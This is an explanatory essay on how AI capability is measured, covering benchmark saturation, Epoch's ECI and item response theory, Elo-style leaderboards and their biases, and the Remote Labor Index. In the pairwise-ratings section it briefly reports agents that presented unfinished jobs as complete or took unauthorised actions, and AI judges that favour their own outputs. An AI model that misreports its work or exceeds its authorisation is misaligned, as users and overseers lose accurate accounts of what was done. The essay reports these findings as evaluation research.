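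New tests do not necessarily last long either. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks from researchers' own work, and the best model in its first results, Claude Opus 5, solved 30.0% of them. In September, OpenAI reported 64.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

First Proof, a project that tests AI on research mathematics, goes further and uses ten new problems in every round. This protects against memorised answers but makes it difficult to compare results over time. First Proof (2026) reports that OpenAI's entry solved seven problems in October 2026, two more than in the previous round. The organisers had also introduced negative marks for wrong answers, which gave systems a reason to leave a problem blank. The improvement is probably real, but with only ten problems in each round, the new set could also have been slightly easier.

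### Partial credit and full completion

A benchmark's builders also have to decide how to score a task that an agent nearly finishes. SWE-bench Verified gives no credit for a task if one test fails. OpenAI reports a "partial score" of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well agents operate a computer, but this does not mean that Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks.

The two rules can produce very different scores for the same work. If each task has ten checks and an agent passes each one independently with the same probability, its chance of completing the whole task is that probability raised to the tenth power.

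| Chance of passing each check | Average partial credit | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

When the agent improves from 70% to 80% on each check, partial credit rises by ten points and full completion by eight. When it improves from 90% to 99%, partial credit rises by nine points and full completion by 55. Progress therefore looks steady when measured by partial credit, but looks like a late breakthrough when measured by full completion. The two scores differ less when failures cluster in the same tasks, and they are equal if the agent always passes either every check in a task or none.

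Partial credit is more informative when almost no agent can finish a task, but full completion is the better measure when an unfinished job is useless, as with a database migration that loses some of the records. Even full marks depend on what the checks cover. FrontierMath checks only the final answer, so a model can get full credit for a shortcut. According to 量子位, Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last Tier 4 problem that AI solved, said that earlier AIs had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

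First Proof's reviewers assessed each solution in full. They judged that GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems correctly but cited earlier work adequately in only four of its ten solutions. The model scores 70% for correctness, and at most 40% if a solution must also have adequate citations.

Published tables do not always show how partly finished tasks were scored. OpenAI lists Agents' Last Exam among its tests of computer use and reports scores of 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra, 55.5% for Claude Opus 5, 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 48.7% for Claude Fable 5. The table does not show whether Astra finished 59% of the tasks or earned 59% of the available credit.

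## The case for composite indices

A composite index draws on several benchmarks, so its series of scores can outlast any one of them. The simplest kind is a weighted average. A widely followed example is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers. Version 5.0.1, current since November 2026, has nine components in four equally weighted categories.

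| Category (25% each) | Components and weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase, multi-week business projects (15%); AutomationBench-AA, workflows across business software (5%); GDP.pdf, questions about long professional documents (5%) |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0, changes to open-source software (15%); Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%) |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (15%); CritPt v2, physics problems (10%) |
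| General | AA-Omniscience, factual accuracy (10%) and avoiding false answers (5%); HLE-Diamond, 1,000 reasoning and knowledge questions (10%) |

Artificial Analysis multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. Raschka gives Mistral Large 4's category scores as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for the general category. Their average is the model's published total of 26.0, allowing for rounding.

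AA-Briefcase produces an Elo-style rating, which Artificial Analysis converts to a percentage by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 counts as 50%. Ratings below 500 count as zero and ratings above 2,500 count as 100%.

The weights in a composite index are a matter of judgment. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis raised the weight of its "agents" category from 25% to 34% because it wanted the index to reflect agentic work more. In the announcement, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56 and GPT-5.5 scored 55 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). With a gap that small, different weights could have reversed the order.

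A weighted average also has to change when its components saturate, because a saturated test adds almost the same amount to every leading model's total. Artificial Analysis dropped IFBench, a test of instruction following, for this reason in June. It had already replaced three well-known benchmarks in January, and the top score fell from 73 to about 50, according to VentureBeat. By October, Artificial Analysis had removed, replaced or upgraded all ten components of the January version, so a score is of little use without its version number.

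Artificial Analysis publishes a separate Progress Index to compare models released years apart. It uses item response theory, as does the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

### Item response theory

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where students often sit different exams. A student who gets 70% on a hard exam may be stronger than one who gets 90% on an easy exam. Item response theory corrects for this by estimating ability and difficulty together.

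Nguyen and Fithian applied it to individual tasks in METR's suite. The ECI treats a whole benchmark as one item, and the model's overall score on it as the response. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Its formula for the expected score of model m on benchmark b is:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

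- C_m is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI.
- D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model should score 50%.
- α_b is the benchmark's slope, or discrimination, which controls how steeply scores rise with capability.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is better at separating models near its difficulty, but it covers a narrower range. A model's expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

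### Comparing models that never took the same test

Suppose an old model has taken only an easy benchmark, a new model has taken only a hard one, and a middle model has taken both. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the slopes are known, at 0.1 for the easy benchmark and 0.2 for the hard one, and that the middle model's capability is 140. Rearranging the formula gives:

C_m − D_b = (log-odds of the score) / α_b

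The middle model scored 88% on the easy benchmark, which is a log-odds of 2. Dividing by 0.1 puts the model 20 points above the benchmark, so the benchmark's difficulty is 120. The old model scored 50% on the same benchmark, so its capability is also 120.

The middle model scored 27% on the hard benchmark, a log-odds of −1. Dividing by 0.2 gives −5, so the model's ability is five points below the benchmark's difficulty. Since the model's ability is 140, the benchmark's difficulty is 145. The new model scored 73%, a log-odds of 1, so its ability is five points above the benchmark's difficulty, at 150.

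| Model | Easy benchmark (difficulty 120) | Hard benchmark (difficulty 145) | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not taken; predicted 0.7% | 120 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 140 |
| New | not taken; predicted 95% | 73% | 150 |

The new model is 30 points ahead of the old one even though they have no test in common. The formula also predicts the two missing scores, and anyone can check these predictions by running the tests.

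A real fit has to estimate the slopes too, by searching for the set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduces the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

### Anchors, priors and current values

The scores alone do not determine the scale. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

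In November 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian version of the fit. According to Barry (2026), *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, this version gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. A Bayesian analysis starts from priors, which describe how plausible different values are before seeing the data. The priors for capability and difficulty are flat over a wide range, from −50 to 50 on an internal scale that Epoch AI later converts. For the slopes, the fit estimates from the data how much benchmarks usually differ, which makes an extreme slope less likely for a benchmark with few results. The fit does not use release dates, developers' names or computing power, so any trend over time has to come from the scores.

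Real scores deviate from the curve. The fit estimates the typical deviation for each benchmark and makes it smaller near 0% and 100%. If the deviation is ten percentage points at an expected score of 50%, it is six points at 90% and two points at 99%. The fit produces a range of plausible capabilities for each model. Epoch AI publishes the mean as the ECI, with an interval that has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right. The two anchor models have no interval because every other model's position is relative to them.

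A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% after normalisation to get an ECI. This rule excludes models whose scores are nearly all at the extremes, where they carry little information. For example, GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 would not count towards its four. Once a model qualifies, the fit includes all its scores, even those outside the range.

The probability distribution used to fit the index cannot produce a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI changes perfect scores to 99.9%. In *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, Tim H (2026) objects to how much this choice affects the index. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a score of 99.9% taken by itself would place a model 69 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% would place it 46 points above. A model's other scores reduce this effect, but the problem will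 grow as more models reach 100%.

Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, on the same scale as the general index. Lee reports a mathematics score of 170 for GPT-6 Astra, which means that it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a model with a general ECI of 170 would be expected to. These domain scores rest on less evidence than the general index, because a model needs only two benchmark scores between 5% and 95% in a domain to get one.

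In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the general index, with Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 just behind at 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). On 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the same publication that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra now hold the top two places.

An eight-point lead is substantial. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, if a model at 166 scores 50%, a model at 174 should score 69%. But Epoch AI changed its method between the October and November reports, so some of the difference may come from the new method rather than progress. A model's value also changes when new results arrive. Fable 5.1 was at 164 in Lee's earlier breakdown and 166 in October.

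### More data and no fixed maximum

The ECI draws on about 40 benchmarks in areas including mathematics, science, video understanding and computer use, a much wider range of work than METR's suite covers. Weak performance on one benchmark, or a fault in it, therefore has less effect on the result.

The data are also easy to obtain, because Ho and colleagues combined existing scores. Unlike a weighted average, their method doesn't require anyone to run every model on every benchmark or choose the weights. Difficult benchmarks provide more information about a strong model's ability, and the fit estimates which benchmarks are difficult from the scores.

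One number per model summarises benchmark scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues compared the scores their formula gave with the actual ones, and the average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 results and 0.81 for those with more than 40. They had fitted the formula to these same scores, so the R² values measure how well the index summarises known results, not how well it forecasts new ones.

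Because old and new benchmarks overlap, the index can cover years in which every individual test saturated. Epoch AI used it to measure how long each top-scoring model kept its lead. GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023. The longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

A long, consistent series could also reveal an acceleration. In simulated data, Ho and colleagues reliably detected within two to three months that the speed of progress had doubled. Anthropic's version of the index, which METR used to measure the company's acceleration, covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method.

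The formula has no maximum capability, so a better model can get a higher rating as long as some benchmark still challenges it. But if all the benchmarks saturate, the index can't separate models either. Estimates at the top of the scale are also less reliable. Ho and colleagues think their fit overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because almost every model scored near zero on them. Near-zero scores show that a benchmark is hard but give little evidence of how hard it is.

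### What a point is worth

Epoch AI accepts that an ECI score means nothing by itself and recommends looking only at differences between models. Ho and colleagues suggest expressing these differences in terms of the gap between familiar models. By that measure, o1-mini was about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" better than GPT-4. They also convert capability into time horizons, although that brings back the uncertainties of METR's measurements.

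Even the differences between ECI scores depend on assumptions. In theory, ten points represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale, but the size of the steps comes from the logistic curve. Lewis compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. Overlapping benchmarks provide a partial check, because one scale has to fit both the top of an easy test and the bottom of a hard one. This check can show that the scale is consistent, but not that equal steps on it are equal increases in ability.

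The objection matters little for rankings, because stretching the scale doesn't change the order of the models. It matters more for claims that progress is accelerating, because steady progress would look like a speed-up if points became easier to gain as models improved.

### Selected results and training for the test

Some of the scores come from the models' developers, who can leave out poor results. If four benchmarks each put a model's capability at 150 and a fifth puts it at 140, the simple average is 148, but leaving out the fifth raises it to 150. Epoch AI tries to reduce this bias by running its own evaluations and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish poor results as well as good ones. A weakness of outside results is that different testers often use different scaffolds for the same benchmark.

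Companies can also train their models for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. If so, the index makes these models look closer to the leading proprietary ones than they are.

An inflated score can also distort the ratings of other models. Suppose the middle model in the worked example scored 88% on the easy benchmark because its training data included the answers, and would otherwise have scored 73%. The benchmark's true difficulty and the old model's true capability would then both be 130. The new model's lead over the old one would shrink from 30 points to 20, although neither model's own scores were inflated. When many models link the benchmarks, one inflated score does much less damage, but adding data does not help if most developers train for the same tests.

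Private tests are a better defence. When Artificial Analysis updated its index in September 2026, it raised the weight of components with private tasks or answers from 40% to 45%, according to an announcement archived by The Code. But outsiders cannot inspect private tasks for the kinds of faults that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

### One dimension or several

The ECI assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false and say they made it for simplicity. The single number leaves out less when models' scores on different benchmarks are closely correlated.

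Benchmarks agree quite well on how they rank models. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. Some of this agreement arises because models released years apart differ on almost any task. As Epoch AI points out, two benchmarks can have a high correlation even when they disagree about current models.

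Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the agreement between benchmarks using principal component analysis. This technique finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much as possible of the rest. The first sum captured about half the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it amounts to a measure of general capability.

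The next sum was only slightly larger than one would expect from random data. It gave positive weight to agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weight to visual tasks and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The remaining sums looked like noise. Many models had not taken every test, so Epoch AI estimated the missing scores from similar cases, which may have made the data look more orderly than they are.

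Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in the errors of their own fit. Claude models did better than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

There are two possible reasons why one dimension explains so much. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and raising it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but companies work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. If that is right, we can infer little from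 a rising ECI about how well models do work that the companies have not trained them to do.

The specialisation was still visible in autumn 2026. GPT-6 Astra's ratings for mathematics and software engineering were six points apart, while its overall lead over Fable 5.1 in the same breakdown was two points. A single index loses little information in a comparison of either model with GPT-4, but it is a poor guide for a programmer choosing between Astra and Fable.

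Adding people to the scale causes a bigger problem, because no single ranking of difficulty fits both people and models. Most people solve nearly all the ARC-AGI puzzles but score close to chance on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, whereas many models do the opposite. In 2026 researchers therefore extended the ECI's method to give each test-taker four ability scores, and included groups of people ranging from average adults to committees of experts. Each benchmark draws on these abilities in different proportions.

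The researchers named the four axes fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy QA" (older question-answering tests), based on the benchmarks that depended most on each. The best models scored above every human group on the scientific axis, though many of its benchmarks reward broad recall more than research ability. The models were roughly level with skilled generalists on agentic work in summer 2026, and they had probably passed average people but not experts on fluid intelligence. The four-axis version predicted held-out scores much better than a single axis did.

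However, it needed stronger assumptions. Only 6% of the possible results were available, and without extra constraints, repeated runs produced different sets of axes. The researchers required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every ability, and nudged the fit towards ranking each new release in a model family above the one before. Even with these constraints, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, mainly on the agentic axis. The nudge also builds some progress over time into the results, which the one-dimensional ECI does not do.

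## The case for pairwise ratings

Pairwise ratings can cover tasks for which nobody can write an answer key, such as designing a good website or writing a persuasive strategy memo. A composite index needs benchmark scores, and a benchmark needs some way of marking each answer. A pairwise rating only needs people to say which of two outputs they prefer, which they can usually do. The rating also has no maximum, because a better model can always raise its rating by beating the current leader.

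### From preferences to ratings

The physicist Arpad Elo developed the rating system that chess players use. On its standard scale, the chance that a judge prefers model A's output to model B's depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

| A's lead in points | Chance that the judge prefers A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
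| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

This is the same logistic curve as in item response theory, with an opponent in place of a test question.

Chess federations update a player's rating after each event because players improve and decline. A released model mostly stays the same, so AI leaderboards usually fit all the comparisons together, using the Bradley–Terry model. Bradley–Terry uses the same formula as chess ratings, but the order of the comparisons does not affect the result.

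Suppose judges prefer A to B in 60 of 100 comparisons. The odds are 1.5, which puts A ahead by 400 · log₁₀(1.5), or 70 points. If they prefer B to C in 75 of 100, the odds are 3 and the lead is 191 points. A should then lead C by 261 points and win 82% of the time, even though judges have never compared the two. If judges do compare them and A wins only 70%, no set of ratings can reproduce all three results. The software then chooses the ratings that make the whole record most probable. With those ratings, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

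AA-Briefcase, the Intelligence Index's test of business projects, launched in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5 in first place, rated 1587, and Claude Opus 4.8 in second, rated 1356. On the standard scale, this 231-point gap means that Fable 5 should beat Opus 4.8 about 79% of the time.

That 79% only partly measures preference, because the rating has three parts. Judges compare two submissions on the quality of the analysis and, separately, on presentation. The third part comes from a rubric, a list of pass-or-fail checks on each submission. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company converts the rubric results into artificial head-to-head matches and combines all three parts into one rating.

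The current version, 1.1, also uses a variant called Crowd-BT to account for unreliable judges. If judges picked the worse submission 10% of the time, a true win rate of 79% would show up as only 73% in their verdicts. Crowd-BT corrects for this, so the new ratings are not comparable with those from June.

### Human votes, agent sessions and AI judges

Arena, which began at UC Berkeley as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena, runs the best-known pairwise leaderboards. A user types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* describes a version in which the models build websites. According to CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena*, two settings of Claude Opus 4.6 led the main text board in spring 2026, with ratings of 1502 and 1501, each with a margin of error of six points.

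Arena does not use pairwise votes for agents. A user may work with one agent for hundreds of turns, and few people would do the same project twice in order to compare two. Arena instead assigns a random model to each session and estimates how much better or worse the session goes than it would with an average model. The score is an equally weighted average of four signals:

- whether users confirm that the task is done
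- whether they praise the agent more than they complain
- how well the agent follows directions and corrections
- how rarely its commands fail through its own mistakes

On 13 August 2026 the agent board covered 49 models and about 1.8 million sessions. Arena ranked Claude Opus 5 first, at 12.19% above average, and Claude Fable 5 second, at 12.01%. GPT-5.6 Sol was 10.86% above average.

The definitions of these signals affect the result. Until September, a model earned credit on the steerability signal for fixing a mistake after a correction but not for avoiding the mistake, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Arena now counts every turn it can judge. In October it made a similar change to the signal for failed commands, and many models' scores shifted.

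Artificial Analysis uses AI judges for GDPval-AA, its benchmark of 220 tasks from OpenAI's GDPval, a collection of professional work from 44 occupations. Each model produces files such as spreadsheets or reports. One of three judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5) then compares two anonymous submissions for the same task, and a tie counts as half a win for each. Early comparisons are spread evenly, but later ones mostly pair models with similar ratings, because less predictable results provide more information.

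AA-Briefcase uses the same three judges for its pairwise comparisons. Its 91 tasks belong to four simulated projects, and an agent may have to search hundreds of emails, chat messages and documents for what it needs. Experts from companies including Google and McKinsey wrote the tasks, all of which are private.

These are the ratings in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* in early December 2026 and Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* in late November, for six models near the top of both:

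| Model | AA-Briefcase (about ±10) | GDPval-AA (about ±25) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1811 | 1838 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1796 | 1866 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1781 | 1830 |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 1729 | 1857 |
| Qwen4 Max (Alibaba) | 1685 | 1809 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1672 | 1856 |

The columns have different zero points, so only differences within a column are meaningful. On GDPval-AA, the top three models are within ten points of one another, well inside the margins of error. On AA-Briefcase, the same three are up to 124 points apart. Claude Fable 5.2, which set the record on the ECI, leads neither leaderboard.

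Effort settings matter more than some differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 is rated 1796 on AA-Briefcase at its maximum setting and 1681 at "high". On the standard scale, the maximum setting should win about two-thirds of comparisons between the two.

### Can a rating saturate?

Ratings have no maximum, which is an advantage over percent-correct scores, but this does not guarantee that they keep measuring progress. Like the ECI, a rating needs an anchor. Artificial Analysis sets one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 on GDPval-AA and GPT-5.5 at 1000 on AA-Briefcase. It had already re-baselined the GDPval-AA scale in June 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. A rise between versions of a scale may therefore reflect only a new baseline.

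The pool of competitors can change even the gaps between ratings. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time, perhaps because each is good at different work. With equal numbers of matches, all three get the same rating. If C leaves the pool, A is rated 70 points above B, although neither has changed. The effect is more direct on Arena's agent board, where a strong newcomer raises the average and so lowers everyone else's score.

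A high rating also does not mean that the work was good enough to use. In Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), Claude Fable 5 led by a wide margin but met every rubric criterion on only 3% of the 91 tasks, or about three. On 31 tasks, no model met even half the criteria. Fable 5's submission would usually have been the best available, but a client would still have needed to correct it. AA-Briefcase includes a rubric for this reason, but its combined rating still doesn't show the pass rate.

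In practice, ratings saturate when judges can no longer see the difference between strong models. Suppose a difference is visible on only one request in ten, and judges choose at random on the rest. A model that wins whenever the difference is visible gets 55% of the votes, a lead of just 35 rating points. Further improvement cannot increase that lead unless it makes the difference visible on more requests.

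More votes help only up to a point. By October 2025, LMArena's *Text Arena* had over 1.3 million votes and still had models tied for first place on hard prompts. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Muse Wonder Full by nine points on GDPval-AA, which corresponds to winning 51.3% of the time. Establishing that lead with 95% confidence would take nearly 6,000 independent comparisons. GDPval-AA has only one submission from each model for each of its 220 tasks, and judging the same files repeatedly does not add independent comparisons.

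Arena's remedy is to use harder tasks, much as one would for a saturated benchmark. In November 2025 it introduced a leaderboard for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of all prompts, and reported that they separated models more sharply. Better judging could also help. In November 2026, Arena reported that AI judges evaluate applications better when the judges can operate them.

Some differences between agents remain hard for users to see. Arena's June 2026 account of its agent board describes agents that left part of a job undone but presented it as complete. A user who believes such an agent may confirm the task as a success. In October, Arena launched a separate index that tracks this behaviour and unauthorised actions.

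### Style and other biases

Voters may also reward something other than quality. ascl1u, a blogger, built a model to predict the winners of Arena votes from features such as length and formatting, without using the meaning of the text. Given a winning and a losing example, the model ranked them correctly about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Word count was the strongest predictor, and flattery made no measurable difference. But style explained only about 4% of the variation in votes.

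In 2024 the research group behind the leaderboard began to adjust for these effects. LMSYS (2024) added four style measures to the Bradley–Terry fit: answer length and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and list items. In simplified form:

log-odds that a voter prefers A = (strength of A − strength of B) + c · (style of A − style of B)

The fit estimates c from the votes, and the strengths then describe how the models would compare if their answers had the same style. But a longer answer sometimes contains more useful information, so correcting for length can remove some of the quality that the rating should capture.

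AA-Briefcase deals with the problem by rating presentation separately. At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 tied with Fable 5 for the best presentation despite being well behind overall. Since July 2026, Arena has also offered a ranking that goes beyond style to account for factual accuracy.

The way Arena collects votes can introduce its own biases. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into contests between two models. Voters in these contests favoured both the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now estimates and removes both effects when it fits the ratings.

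### Choosing which model to submit

Developers can raise a rating by choosing which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few large companies had privately tested many versions of their models on the leaderboard and could choose to publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

Choosing the highest-rated of 27 versions raises the score even if all the versions are equally good, because every rating contains some luck. On average, the highest of 27 such ratings will be too high by about two standard errors, roughly the published margin of error.

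Versions of a model may also differ in how well they suit the voters. Meta got its high position on the leaderboard with a different version of Llama 4 from the one people could download. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying that the released version "actually has no tuning for that at all" and so ranked lower.

LMArena replied that its policy on private testing was public and that such testing was open to any developer. But a company that tests more versions still has more chances of getting a high score through luck or tuning. In September 2025, LMArena began marking the score of a model tested before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes came in. The new votes correct for luck but not for tuning a model to appeal to voters.

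*The Leaderboard Illusion* also objected that some companies' models appeared in far more contests than others, which gave those companies more data on what voters like. In July 2025, LMArena started giving less weight to over-represented contests. This makes the ratings fairer, but those companies still get more data. That month LMArena also tightened its filters, discarding about 10% of votes as duplicates and up to 4% because the user had tried to find out which model was answering. In December it published the ranking code.

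### When models judge models

AI judges are faster than people, and since July 2026 Arena has used automatic scores for new models while human votes accumulate. But in September, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans prefer those same responses.

An LLM evaluator that prefers its own answers need not be biased. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that a strong model's answers may be better, and that earlier studies could not tell whether they were because they relied mainly on subjective tasks. Arena's comparison with human voters avoids part of this problem, though the voters have biases too.

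GDPval-AA originally used a single judge, Gemini 3 Pro. A panel of three dilutes any one judge's preference but does not eliminate it. Suppose Claude Opus 5 chose a Claude model over an equally good rival 60% of the time, while the other two judges were neutral. If each judge decided a third of the comparisons, the Claude model would win 53.3% of them overall and gain 23 points.

A bias of that size would be enough to reverse the order of Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder Full on GDPval-AA, but it would account for only just over a quarter of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 82-point lead over Muse Wonder Full on AA-Briefcase. Having a judge on the panel also doesn't guarantee a high rating, since OpenAI has one on both panels but no model in the top 15 of either leaderboard.

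## The case for counting money earned

A price is a more practical standard than a pairwise rating, which can place one agent's work above another's even when no client would accept either. If a client pays a freelancer $200 for a logo, the logo is worth at least that much to the client, and an agent that delivers an equally good one has done $200 worth of work. Prices also put different trades in one unit. Clients have already paid for both logos and floor plans, so nobody has to decide how many points one deserves compared with the other.

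Measuring agents by the money they earn leads directly to questions about jobs and wages. When agents' results on freelance projects jumped in July 2026, the newsletter Import AI (2026) compared the growth of AI capabilities with the growth of people's comparative advantage, the work that is still relatively worth giving to a person.

Researchers turn money into a score in three ways:

- Total payouts are the combined price of the jobs that an agent completes.
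- The automation rate is the share of projects completed acceptably, with every project counting equally whatever its price.
- Profit is what an agent makes by running a business, simulated or real.

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, from early 2025, popularised total payouts as a measure of AI ability. According to *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025), the benchmark has over 1,400 real freelance software engineering jobs from Upwork, worth $1 million in total, and the leading models of the time failed most of them. That paper also introduced another benchmark that is easier to score automatically. But its prices are estimates, so it lacks the method's main attraction, which is using amounts that clients really paid.

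### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) covers a much wider range of trades. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 projects in fields including 3D modelling, architecture, video, audio and data analysis. Most came from Upwork freelancers, who sold the researchers samples of their past work. Each project includes the brief, the input files, the professional's finished work, and the price and hours the professional reported.

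*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports a median price of $200 and a median time of 11.5 hours per project. A few large projects raise the averages to about $600 and 28.9 hours. Together, the projects are worth $143,991, or roughly $21 an hour.

An agent gets the brief and the files and works alone. Three evaluators then compare its deliverable with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

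The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they agree on work that comes close to the standard. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of deliverables at random would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent was Manus, with an automation rate of 2.5%. Many failures were basic. Some agents delivered corrupt files, and others delivered videos that were far too short, such as eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. In June 2026 the highest rate was still only 4.17%. *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (Dunham, 2026) quotes Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI as saying that "we are still in this very low region."

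Agents' scores moved out of that range within weeks. The July scores below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The November scores come from Anthropic's comparisons, as reported in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026).

| Results published | Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| By June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
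| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Some outlets gave Fable 5's rate as 16.1%, including The Decoder in *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). A rate of 16.1% matches 35 acceptances out of 218. The later figure of 15.8% matches 38 out of 240, so the evaluators have probably since finished the set.

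Part of the rise came from giving agents more time and better tools. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that the first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even though it already had much more time and software than the first agents, so better models must account for much of the later increase.

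Human evaluation makes the RLI slow and expensive to run. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, which would have accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as human evaluators did.

### Equal shares and unequal earnings

Total payouts and automation rates can lead to very different assessments of the same agents. Suppose a benchmark has 90 jobs that pay $100 each and 10 that pay $3,000 each. The 10 large jobs account for $30,000 of the $39,000 total.

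| | Small jobs completed | Large jobs completed | Share of jobs | Money earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 20 | 0 | 20% | $2,000 |
| Agent B | 12 | 8 | 20% | $25,200 |

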